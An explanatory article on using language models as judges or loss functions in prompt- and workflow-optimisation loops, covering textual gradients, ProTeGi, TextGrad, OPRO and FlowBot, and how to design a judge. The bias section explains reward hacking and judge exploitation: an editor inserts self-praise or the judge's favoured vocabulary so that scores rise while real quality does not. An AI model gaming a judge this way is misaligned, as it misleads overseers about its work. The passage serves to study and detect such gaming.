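# Using a language model as the loss function: how the optimisation loop works and how far its feedback can be trusted

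## What it means for a language model to act as a loss function

A loss function is a formula that turns a model's mistakes into one number, and training a model consists largely of making that number smaller. But nobody can write such a formula for much of what people now want from language models (programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, that read text and produce more of it). For example, no equation measures how good an essay is, or how well a page of instructions will serve a customer-support system. Since about 2023, developers have often used another language model, called the judge, in place of the formula. The judge reads an output and returns a verdict, which an optimiser uses to decide what to change or keep.

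Developers borrowed the idea along with the training terms "loss", "gradient", "descent" and "backpropagation". Not all of the mathematics behind these terms carries over, and the missing parts explain much of what can go wrong.

### Loss, gradient and chain rule

Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, uses a straight line to predict the miles per gallon of seven cars from their heaviness in thousands of pounds: prediction = w × heaviness + b. Training has to find good values for the parameters w and b. Both start at zero, so the first prediction for every car is zero miles per gallon. The loss is the average squared error, which starts at 303.71.

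The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Here the rates are −119.7 for w and −34.3 for b, so a tiny increase in either parameter lowers the loss. One step of gradient descent moves each parameter against its rate, scaled by a small number called the step size, here 0.01:

new w = 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) ≈ 1.2

new b = 0 − 0.01 × (−34.3) ≈ 0.34

The loss drops to 170.84, and four more steps bring it down to 42.17.

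The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current parameters. The best line through these seven cars slopes downwards, since heavier cars go fewer miles on a gallon, yet the early steps increase the slope w. The gradient does show which way is downhill from the current point, and if the loss is smooth, a small enough step in that direction is guaranteed to lower it.

The figure of −119.7 comes from the chain rule. The first car weighs 3,500 pounds and gets 18 miles per gallon. At a prediction of zero, its squared error changes at a rate of −36 per unit of prediction, and the prediction changes by 3.5 per unit of w. The product of these two rates is −126, the rate at which the error changes per unit of w. Averaging the corresponding products for all seven cars gives −119.7. The multiplication is exact for a chain of any length, so backpropagation, which applies the chain rule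 backwards through a network, can calculate a rate for each of billions of parameters.

A prompt can't be adjusted in small steps as w can, because nothing corresponds to adding 0.01 to the word "carefully". Even where a loss exists, such as the share of questions answered wrongly, it therefore has no slope to follow. For an essay, there is no numerical loss at all. In a chain of calls to a closed model, which is available only through an interface, the developer also can't see the weights and so can't compute the rates of change inside the chain. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that a developer who has the weights can backpropagate as far as the prompt's embedding, the vectors of numbers into which the model converts words. With a closed model, the developer can use only gradient-free methods.

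*∇-Reasoner* (2026) is an exception because it computes true gradients. It represents each choice of word by continuous scores over the whole vocabulary and differentiates the loss with respect to those scores. The loss combines the probability the language model assigns to the text with the output of a reward model, a network that maps an answer to a number. The method requires differentiating through both networks, which isn't possible with a judge that returns written feedback through a commercial interface.

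### What a judge can return

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two common forms of verdict. The judge can grade each response on its own, against a rubric or an answer key, or it can compare several responses and pick the best. A text optimiser usually adds a written critique to the verdict.

Forms of feedback differ greatly in how much information they carry. A preference between two outputs carries at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. A critique can name the fault and imply the repair. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a model had to improve the code for a drawing of a unicorn, and the feedback included remarks such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of diagnostic feedback the text-optimisation analogue of the gradient.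 In its tests on prompts, circle packing and code for graphics processors, search with such feedback converged four to six times faster than search with a score alone, and reached higher final scores. But the feedback there can include compiler errors, profiler readings and geometric measurements as well as critiques, so the result is evidence for the value of informative feedback in general and only partly for the value of a judge's opinions.

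The term "textual gradient" goes back to ProTeGi, a 2023 prompt optimiser. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to whole systems of model calls and describes the term as a metaphor. A true gradient has three properties that a critique lacks.

Step size is the plainest. In the car example, 0.01 fixes how far to move. "Be more concise" leaves open whether to cut a clause or half the page, and the editor, the model that does the rewriting, has to settle it somehow. Melcer and colleagues note that the step size is simply undefined in the analogy. Counting changed words does not help much either, because a one-line instruction can alter a model's behaviour everywhere while a long addition does almost nothing. (A bare score or preference is worse off still, having no direction to scale.)

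A critique does not guarantee improvement, even when the edit is small. Lee and colleagues concede that textual feedback is approximate, sometimes contradicts itself, and may not lead to convergence. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how often rewrites help by letting Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and testing every candidate on 600 held-out examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on a question-classification task it did so in 75 to 100% of cases. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites beat the instruction they started from. The models were small and worked from examples of their own failures without a critique, so the percentages may not carry over to a strong judge and editor, although somewhat stronger rewriters changed them little. Because rewrites often fail to help, most text optimisers score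 each candidate before accepting it, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes each step without this check.

Finally, textual feedback has no exact chain rule. Suppose a prompt produces an answer, and the answer receives an evaluation. One model call generates an explanation of how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. A second call takes the prompt, the answer and that explanation, and generates advice on changing the prompt. This is the same order as backpropagation, but the second call generates new feedback from the explanation instead of multiplying known rates of change, and a mistake in the explanation carries over into the advice. When one prompt feeds several answers, the textual version joins the comments together instead of adding up numerical contributions, and the comments can conflict.

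### What the verdict is used for

Rewriting text is the most literal imitation of gradient descent. A judge criticises the text and an editor revises it, while the model's weights don't change. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this to a single answer. It uses one prompt to get a textual loss, another to turn that loss into revision instructions, and a further call to carry them out.

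In selection, the model produces several answers, the judge scores or compares them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. The judge only has to give a score or a preference, without explaining it. Selection cannot repair an answer because it only picks from what the model already produces, though with enough samples it can find very unusual answers.

Training can also use a verdict to update a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) becomes more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. Because weights are numbers, the update can follow a real gradient. That gradient points towards higher scores from the judge, so it improves the work only as far as the score reflects quality. A written critique must be converted into rewards before it can be used this way. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches the clauses of a critique to the parts of the output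 they concern and gives each part its own reward.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these uses by what they change. Rewriting a prompt produces a text that anyone can read and roll back, even if its effects are hard to foresee. Selection may leave the generating model unchanged. Training produces a new set of weights, and it is hard to find what changed in them. Real systems combine these uses. For example, a prompt optimiser typically writes several candidates and then selects among them.

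A separate distinction cuts across all this, between improving one answer and improving a prompt that must work on many inputs. If the task is to fix a particular piece of code or pack circles into a particular square, the text under revision is itself the product, and it only has to be good once. A system prompt for mathematics questions has to help with questions nobody has asked yet. Agrawal and colleagues write the difference into their objective. In the single-task case the optimiser maximises the score of one text. In the general case it draws its feedback from training examples and maximises the average score over a separate validation set. (They add a mode in between, where related problems share discoveries but each keeps its own solution.)

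When the loop optimises a single answer, one lucky verdict can decide the outcome because there are no other inputs to average over, but a mistake affects only that answer. When it optimises a prompt, luck partly averages out across inputs, but the prompt can overfit the examples used to choose it, and a bad instruction that goes unnoticed affects every later answer.

### True quality, bias and noise

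Whatever the use, the optimiser sees a score and wants quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two in one line:

judge's score = true quality + consistent bias + random noise

The error in a judge's score has two parts: noise, which changes when the judge scores the same output again and averages towards zero over repeated scorings, and bias, which stays the same each time. True quality is an idealisation. In practice, it means what a measure independent of the judge can show, such as hidden tests or expert review.

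A judge's bias can be large. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and the same five models graded all the answers. The answers of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that switched from Claude to Llama halfway through a project would record a gain of 2.4 points even if the answers hadn't changed. Qwen rated its own answers level with the best, although the panel as a whole ranked them last.

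Adding more questions does not reduce the error from differences between judges. For Claude's answers, those differences contributed a variance of about 0.43 to the benchmark score, while all the random sources together, which more questions would reduce, contributed only about 0.015 after averaging over 80 questions. These figures understate the problem, because Zhu and colleagues measured each judge against the panel's average, which hides any bias that all five judges share.

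What bias and noise do to an optimiser depends on their form. Suppose three candidate answers have true qualities of 8, 7 and 6, and C contains a sentence praising its own thoroughness. The figures are invented:

| Answer | True quality | Judge adds 1 to everything | One noisy scoring | Judge adds 2.5 for self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 |
| C (praises itself) | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

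The constant bias does not change the ranking. A still wins, and an optimiser that only compares candidates under one judge makes the same choice it would make with perfect information. The bias matters when the loop uses an absolute threshold, such as "stop when the score reaches 9".

In the noisy column, B scores higher than A by chance. If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this reversal happens about 24% of the time. Paying to score each answer four times and averaging the results cuts that to about 8%.

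Repeating the scoring does not help with the last column. C wins every time, so more precise measurement only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. Worse, an editor can add self-praise. Adding the same sentence to A raises its score from 8 to 10.5 while its quality stays at 8. This can happen simply because the optimiser keeps what scores well, without any notion of deceiving the judge. Wang and colleagues studied biases towards self-praise, particular words, blessing phrases and fixed formats, all of which a model can learn to supply. They call it reward hacking when the average bias term rises and true quality does not. When the evaluator is a language model, a more specific name is judge exploitation.

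The same distinction applies to pass/fail verdicts, though the arithmetic is slightly different. A judge that passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones turns a true gain of ten percentage points into a measured gain of seven, which is too small but in the right direction. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that if the judge's accuracy differs between the old version and the new one, the comparison itself is biased, and sampling more tasks does not remove the bias.

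Wahi reports that a change to a prompt in a production system raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt produced explanations in the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects with the same precision as before. Someone who looked only at the scores would have seen a large improvement. Anyone who runs such a loop, or has to decide whether to believe the results of someone else's, needs to know when a rise in the judge's score means better work.

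## Running the loop: judge, critique, edit

A loop that improves a prompt has six steps per iteration. A model answers a question using the current prompt, and a judge or a program evaluates the answer. One model call then works out how the answer should change, and another works out how the prompt should change to produce that change in the answer. The editor rewrites the prompt, and the system tests the new version and decides whether to keep it. A loop that improves a single answer is shorter because the editor rewrites the answer directly.

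### One iteration by hand

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to improve a prompt for counting questions. The original prompt was "You will answer a reasoning question. Think step by step", followed by an instruction to put the number on the last line, after the word "Answer". With this prompt, GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, got 77.8% of the test questions right.

One sample question lists seven kinds of vegetable, with three yams listed fourth and one of each other kind, and asks for the total number of vegetables. The question and wrong answer in the iteration below come from the paper, but the two critiques and the new prompt are invented for illustration.

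1. The model numbers the items from 1 to 7, writes "3 yams" next to the fourth, and answers 7. The right total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9.
2. A short program takes the last number in the answer and compares it with the reference answer. They differ, so the answer scores 0.
3. GPT-4o, a stronger model, explains how the answer should change: "This counts kinds of vegetable. The yams should add 3 to the total, not 1."
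4. A second call to GPT-4o, with the prompt, the question, the answer and that comment as its input, explains how the prompt should change: "The prompt never mentions quantities. Ask for the number of each item before the total."
5. A third call turns this advice into a new prompt: "You will answer a reasoning question. Write down how many there are of each item, then add the numbers." The line about the format stays.
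6. GPT-3.5 answers 100 validation questions with the new prompt. If it gets more of them right than before, the new prompt replaces the old one.

The real run had 12 iterations of three questions each. The final prompt includes the instruction "List each item and its quantity in a clear and consistent format", along with advice to sum directly from the list, check that each item is relevant and double-check the count. Test accuracy rose to 91.9%, but we can't tell from that figure which instructions caused the improvement.

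TextGrad's documentation shows one real iteration on a similar question, which GPT-3.5 answered with 7 instead of 10. The feedback recommended an explicit summation, the new prompt included an instruction to count each item individually, and the next answer was 10. But this was the same question that had produced the feedback, so the correct answer is little evidence that the new prompt would help with other questions.

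Validation accounts for most of the calls. Each iteration of the counting run needed three answers, at most six pieces of feedback (two per question), one rewrite and a hundred validation answers. Over 12 iterations, that makes about 1,300 calls, 1,200 of them for validation. Validation's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the calls, because it uses the cheaper model and the feedback calls have longer inputs.

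Steps 3 and 4 can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In another of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' examples, the model had correctly counted eight animals. The feedback treated the goal as making the answer-checking program run faster and recommended a shorter reply, "Total animals: 8", which breaks the format the prompt requires. The next call then had to improve the prompt to satisfy this feedback.

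### ProTeGi

The critique-and-edit loop for prompts goes back to ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) presented in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. They tested it on four yes/no tasks: detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot break its rules), hate speech, false statements, and sarcasm in Arabic. Engineers wrote the starting prompts in one quick pass. A language model wrote the critiques and edits, but it did not grade the results. Every example had a known label, so the researchers scored the prompts by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged.

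ProTeGi keeps up to four prompts at a time. In each round it does the following with each of them:

1. It runs the prompt on a minibatch of 64 examples, collects the errors and sorts them into groups of four.
2. For each group, it asks a model for four reasons why the prompt could have led to these errors. Each reason is a textual gradient.
3. For each reason, it asks the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem.
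4. It asks for two paraphrases of each rewritten prompt, in case a different wording works better.

A group of four errors thus produces four rewrites and eight paraphrases. To limit computation, ProTeGi draws eight new prompts at random for each old one, then selects four prompts for the next round from up to 32 candidates. This is a beam search, which carries several promising candidates forward instead of only one. With the same limit on calls, it reached an F1 of 0.85 on jailbreaks, against 0.82 for a search that followed one prompt at a time and 0.80 for a single large round of candidates.

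Testing 32 candidates thoroughly in every round would be expensive. Pryzant and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler has to find the best of several machines with as few pulls as possible. Here each prompt is a machine, and a pull means testing it on some examples. One of their methods always tests next the prompt with the highest value of

estimated score + c × √(log t / N)

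where t counts the rounds of testing so far, N is the number of examples already spent on that prompt, and c, which they set to 2, controls how much to explore. A prompt gets more tests if it is doing well or if it has had few. With an average of 25 tests per prompt, this led to an F1 of 0.83 on jailbreaks, while spreading the tests evenly led to 0.77.

Selection also guards against bad critiques. In one example, the starting prompt failed to flag a user who asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". According to the critique, the prompt was too narrowly focused on jailbreaks, and the edit turned it into a prompt for detecting messages about child grooming, which is a different task. Such a prompt should do badly on the labelled examples, so selection should remove it.

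On average, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by 15.3% and a search that only paraphrased them, without critiques, by 3.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying many wordings and keeping the best, and a smaller part from the critiques. A repeat with 12 trials per task and very few tests per prompt supports this. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 81% with critiques and 76% without, and the difference on the other three tasks was one or two points. The main results use the best test score among the final prompts, which favours ProTeGi in the comparison with a single starting prompt. Performance peaked after about three rounds on all four tasks, and a run could take more than an hour.

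### TextGrad

ProTeGi improves one prompt for one model call. Yuksekgonul and colleagues extended the loop to any text in a system of several calls. Their software records a computation graph, in which each text (a prompt, a question, an answer, an evaluation) is a node, and edges connect it to the texts produced from it. The developer marks which texts may change and describes the role of each one, which affects how the editor changes it. If the role of an answer is "the final numerical answer", the editor tends to cut it down to a number, but if the role mentions reasoning, the editor tends to keep the reasoning.

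Two prompt templates do most of the work. The gradient operator puts step 4 of the worked iteration in general form, for any text x and the output y that it led to:

feedback on x = LLM(x, y, feedback on y)

The update step then asks for a new version:

new x = LLM(x, feedback on x)

The templates stay the same whether x is a prompt, a program or a molecule. The full gradient template forbids the model to write the new version itself, and tells it to give no feedback where the output is already right. (The comment about the eight animals shows that a model may not comply.)

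The update template includes a warning to the editor that the feedback may be noisy. In an example from the TextGrad documentation, a judge listed three errors in a solution to 3x² − 7x + 2 = 0. One was that the denominator should be 2a, not 6, but a is 3, so the denominator was already correct. The editor still produced the correct roots, 2 and 1/3. This is reassuring about the loop, but the editor may have solved the equation again with little help from the critique.

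When x feeds several outputs, TextGrad joins the comments together:

feedback on x = all of the LLM(x, y, feedback on y), one for each output y

The editor gets each comment along with the context it came from. Batches work the same way. In the counting run, the editor used the comments from three questions in one rewrite, which makes the prompt less likely to change to suit a single odd question.

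Constraints are sentences added to the editor's prompt, such as a required format for the last line. Models follow them less reliably when there are many. In TextGrad, momentum means only that the editor is also given earlier versions of the text, whereas in ordinary training it carries part of the previous steps into the next one, which makes the updates smoother.

Each iteration on a graph with n edges takes at most n extra model calls for feedback, plus one call to rewrite each text that changes. Improving a single answer takes three calls per iteration: one to evaluate it, one to give feedback and one to rewrite it. Five iterations on a programming problem therefore take 15 calls on top of the first attempt.

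### Where TextGrad's verdicts came from

The 2024 preprint reports gains on very different tasks, with equally different sources for the loss. Most experiments used GPT-4o throughout. For counting, school mathematics and word sorting, GPT-4o gave the feedback while GPT-3.5 answered the questions.

| Task | What supplied the loss | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems from LeetCode | A model's critique, informed by a few unit tests | 23% → 36% solved, on hidden tests |
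| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | A model's opinion, with no reference answer | 51.0% → 55.0% |
| MMLU exam questions in machine learning | A model's opinion, with no reference answer | 85.7% → 88.4% |
| MMLU exam questions in college physics | A model's opinion, with no reference answer | 91.2% → 95.1% |
| Counting objects | A program comparing the answer with a reference answer | 77.8% → 91.9% |
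| GSM8K, school mathematics | A program comparing the answer with a reference answer | 72.9% → 81.1% |
| Sorting words | A model comparing the answer with a reference answer | 76.7% → 79.8% |
| Designing drug-like molecules | A docking simulator and a druglikeness formula, whose figures a model turned into criticism | Both measures improved for all 58 target proteins |
| Planning radiotherapy | Dose calculations, which a model compared with clinical goals | Better dose figures than the clinical plans of five patients |

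Only the science and exam questions test a loop that runs on a model's opinion alone, and the gains on them are small. The gain of four percentage points on GPQA is about eight of its 198 questions. The gains are three questions out of 112 in machine learning and three or four out of 92 in physics. TextGrad also took a majority vote over the successive versions of each answer, while the baseline had a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from voting.

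The programming result is more reliable, because the loop did not use LeetCode's hidden tests. But an earlier method, Reflexion, in which a model also reflects on failed tests and tries again, solved 31% of the same 39 problems. TextGrad solved about two more, averaged over five runs. On counting, TextGrad did clearly better than the prompt optimiser DSPy, which adds worked examples to the prompt and reached 84.9%. The two tied on GSM8K and word sorting.

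The molecules and radiotherapy plans scored well on the same kind of calculation that the loop was optimising. This shows that a model can turn simulator readings into useful edits, but not that the drugs would work or that the plans would be better for patients. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory and clinical tests would be needed to show that. The journal version, *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), also covers optimising agentic systems, in which models act over several steps.

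### Loops without a critique

A loop can also leave out steps 3 and 4 and show the editor past attempts with their scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, OPRO, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. The editor sees the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with three sample questions and their answers. It is then asked for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. OPRO makes this request eight times per step, scores the eight new instructions and updates the list.

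The score is accuracy against reference answers, so no judge is involved. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues scored each instruction on 3.5% of the training questions, about 260. Scoring an instruction therefore took about 260 calls, compared with one call to write it. A full run at the default of 200 steps could need more than 400,000 answers.

The best instruction it found for Google's PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the test questions, against 60.8% for the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", and 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", the best of the human-written ones. The scores do help the editor. When Yang and colleagues hid the numbers and kept only the order of the instructions, the search did worse. Iterating helped too, since the best of 50 instructions written in one go was still the starting one. (On other tasks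 a single rewrite often does as well as a longer search.)

The same experiments show that the effect of an edit is hard to predict from its meaning. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. An editor has to find such differences by trial and error, even if it gets a critique as well as scores, because a critique addresses what the prompt asks for and not how a particular model responds to the wording.

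Yang and colleagues also tried showing the editor questions that earlier instructions had got wrong instead of random ones, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the editor could not tell from the errors alone what had caused them. ProTeGi and PE2, another optimiser, both ask for the cause in a separate call before any rewriting. PE2's template, which *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces next to OPRO's, asks the model to compare the wrong predictions with the correct answers and give a reason for the failure.

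Leaving out the critique removes one source of mistakes but makes the loop depend entirely on the score. Even when OPRO scored prompts against reference answers, accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the examples used for optimisation than on new ones. If a judge supplied the scores, the editor would pick up whatever features the judge favours, just as it picks up phrases that help with arithmetic. OPRO also needs a capable editor, as *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) describes in its account of the method's limitations with small models.

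### From prompts to workflows

Many systems now chain several model calls together, for example one to search, one to extract an answer and one to verify it. TextGrad's method should suit them, but *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways its feedback can fail in long chains. The feedback can grow at every step until it hides the important points or no longer fits into the model's input. If each step compresses the feedback instead, it can lose detail until the earliest prompts get only generic advice. Both failures can happen with as few as 10 to 20 steps, and the paper proposes updating each step locally as a remedy.

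*TextResNet* (2026) tested TextGrad on chains of 5 to 20 steps built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. TextGrad's performance fell quickly as the chains got longer, and summarising the feedback made it worse. These results come from developers of rival methods, but they fill a gap because, as far as Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) could tell when they wrote *FLOWBOT*, TextGrad's own experiments had all been on single-layer systems.

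FlowBot optimises the workflow as well as the prompts. In its outer loop, a model reviews complete runs and their results and suggests which steps to add, remove, merge or reorder. The inner loop then passes feedback from the last step back to the first and rewrites each step's prompt. With six steps and a batch of five examples, one round of the inner loop takes 30 feedback calls and six rewrites. FlowBot runs ten such rounds per batch, then checks the workflow on validation examples. At the end, it keeps the version that did best.

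FlowBot averaged 69.8 on four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 61.1 for TextGrad. Trace, which gives the optimiser a record of the whole run, averaged 57.9. The better version of GEPA, which evolves a pool of prompts by reflecting on their runs, averaged 68.7. FlowBot had to create its own workflows, while the other methods started from ones that people had designed. But GEPA did better on two of the four benchmarks, and the figures for the other methods come from GEPA's developers.

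Yu and colleagues also removed parts of FlowBot to see what each contributed. They used HotpotQA in two versions, one in which the system has to search for documents and one in which it gets them:

| Version of FlowBot | With search | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| One call writes the feedback for all steps | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompts change, workflow stays as it was after the first batch | 60.1 | 72.1 |

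Changing the workflow added 8 to 13 points, while passing feedback back step by step added only 2 to 4. On these figures, being able to add a missing step matters much more than closely imitating backpropagation, though Yu and colleagues call both crucial.

Whether FlowBot costs less than AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code, depends on the task. Over six benchmarks, FlowBot needed about 55,000 calls and $48 to reach its best validation results, while AFlow needed 338,000 calls and $131. On school mathematics, however, FlowBot cost $7.68 and AFlow $0.42. Much of the expense occurs only once, because a strong model can write the feedback during optimisation and a cheap one can do the work afterwards, as with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In one of FlowBot's tests, feedback from a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter version from 42% to 68% on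 HotpotQA with search.

One of FlowBot's training runs shows how feedback passes through a longer chain of steps. The question was when a certain basketball team's university was founded, and the correct answer was 1846, for Bucknell University. The fourth of six steps extracted 1846 correctly. The fifth, which was supposed to verify it, wrongly connected the team's captain with the University of Kentucky and changed the answer to 1865. The feedback was written with access to the reference answer, and the critique of the fifth step identified the wrong year and recommended better checks.

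The critique of the fourth step was more confused. It approved of the extraction, but it also repeated the fifth step's claim that 1846 conflicted with "authoritative historical data", and suggested that the fourth step flag such uncertainty. A correct step therefore received advice based on a later step's mistake. The edit to the fifth step was also weak, because it told the model to compare candidate answers with common knowledge or authoritative sources, although the error had come from trusting a false memory over the retrieved text. A verification prompt from a finished HotpotQA workflow is safer because it requires answers to be "strictly grounded in the retrieved evidence".

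## Writing the judge's prompt and choosing its context

Suppose an assistant answers questions from retrieved documents, and a judge has to check its answers and suggest improvements. A first attempt at the judge's prompt might look like this:

> Rate the answer below from 1 to 10 and suggest how to improve it.
>
> Answer: {answer}

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which this kind of prompt fails. A user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not work out the cost from them. A judge that got only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When the same judge also got the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

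### What the judge has to see

A better model doesn't make up for missing documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of statements to check against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

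In a loop, a judge that lacks context can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model answer requests with constraints that a program could check, then revise its answers according to a judge's reports. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the constraints. Reports from a judge that could not see the request lowered this to 70%, and further rounds lowered it more. Telling the model to revise without any report raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. Hiding the whole request is an extreme test, but a judge that saw the request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. Many real judges also lack the constraints, because the usual templates have no place for the system prompt that the answer had to follow.

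The inputs help in different ways. In another of these experiments, the source text accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors, and a statement of the requirements did most to reduce false complaints, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the user's question improved neither. The judge also doesn't need the whole source: the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, while burying the source among ten irrelevant documents cost 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints by about a seventh. (Kumar and colleagues had committed themselves to numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested came true, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory that led to them.)

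For code and plans, the most useful context is often a test result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave TextGrad's code judge local test results along with the problem and the program. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) measures how much a checking program helps a model plan how to restack blocks. With feedback from the checker, the share of workable plans rose from 55.0% to 69.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.2% to 94.7% for Claude 3.5. The same step also adjusted the prompt, so the checker's feedback may not account for the whole gain.

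Including the answering model's own reasoning is riskier. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that one small judge, Qwen3-8B, passed 63.8% of answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, while its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. A long argument for a wrong answer can evidently make a weak judge pass it. Unless the reasoning itself needs checking, it seems safer to give the judge the tool and test results and leave the reasoning out.

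### Reference answers

A reference answer makes judges more consistent with each other. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average pairwise agreement among 11 open models used as judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference. Judges can agree on a wrong verdict, so this is evidence of less variation but not direct evidence of better judgement. One reference gives most of the benefit, since the judges' average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% with a vote over five.

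Whether a reference improves the judge's verdict depends on how many good answers the task allows. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of the precision gained by showing the judge the article. Precision here is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. The judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that a judge also often fails to follow a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. This matters most for recent or specialised facts, for which a developer is most likely to supply a reference.

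### Rubrics and scales

Detailed instructions have less effect on accuracy than one might expect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models prompts at three levels of detail, from a bare instruction to a long text with scoring principles and many examples. In one task, the judges compared answers to 600 hard exam questions with the verified answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the level of detail rarely changed that. (The figure is somewhat flattering, because the judges' own majority verdicts supplied most of the labels.)

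The detailed prompts did change the kind of mistake judges made. The share of errors that were wrong answers accepted as correct fell by 28.9 percentage points, or roughly six answers, given about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. This shift still matters because a loop keeps what the judge accepts, so a judge that errs towards rejection is usually safer, and harder tasks would produce many more errors. Changing the model could move the same share by as much as 56.1 points, so a prompt that makes one judge strict may leave another lenient.

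Detailed prompts help more when the criterion is vague. They raised the judges' agreement with human raters from 0.910 to 0.941 (1 would be perfect) when rating how toxic a sentence was, but made little difference when rating positive or negative sentiment. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity, probably because zero looks like "neutral" when it is meant as the midpoint. Scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than scales with seven steps.

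*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) suggests that telling the judge what separates a 3 from a 4 helps more than defining "good". For essay scoring, instructions that made the judge distinguish between adjacent scores raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the correct scores from 0.430 to 0.462, and Qwen3.7-Max improved by a similar amount, to 0.473. The choice between scoring answers singly and comparing them in pairs depends on tests that a later section covers.

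### Error, direction and size

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists three kinds of output from a judge: a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the work. A loop can run on the result alone. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives an example of a textual loss with only two possible values, one for predictions that match the correct label and one for those that don't. The model that writes the critique then has to produce the explanation and feedback itself.

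Feedback that includes both the error and the direction of change leaves the optimiser less to guess. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, use the example of a cup of coffee. A low score could be due to its temperature, acidity, roast or sweetness. A complaint that the temperature is wrong rules out the other causes, but doesn't show whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler. A complaint that the coffee is too hot shows that the next cup should be cooler, though not by how much.

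To test this, Nie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search for the lowest point of four mathematical functions without seeing the formulas. The models had ten attempts, each a pair of numbers. In one condition they got only the function's value. In another they also learned which of the two numbers to change, and in a third they got the slope, which shows which way to change each number. Feedback helped both models, and their final answers came about as close to the lowest point as those of ordinary gradient descent. GPT-4 could make some progress from past values alone.

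In another condition, a model had to infer the direction from past attempts and their values. This worked better than no feedback but less well than the true slope. This condition is the closest to judging open-ended work, because nobody can calculate which way an essay should change. The experiment shows the value of a correct direction, but a judge's direction may be wrong.

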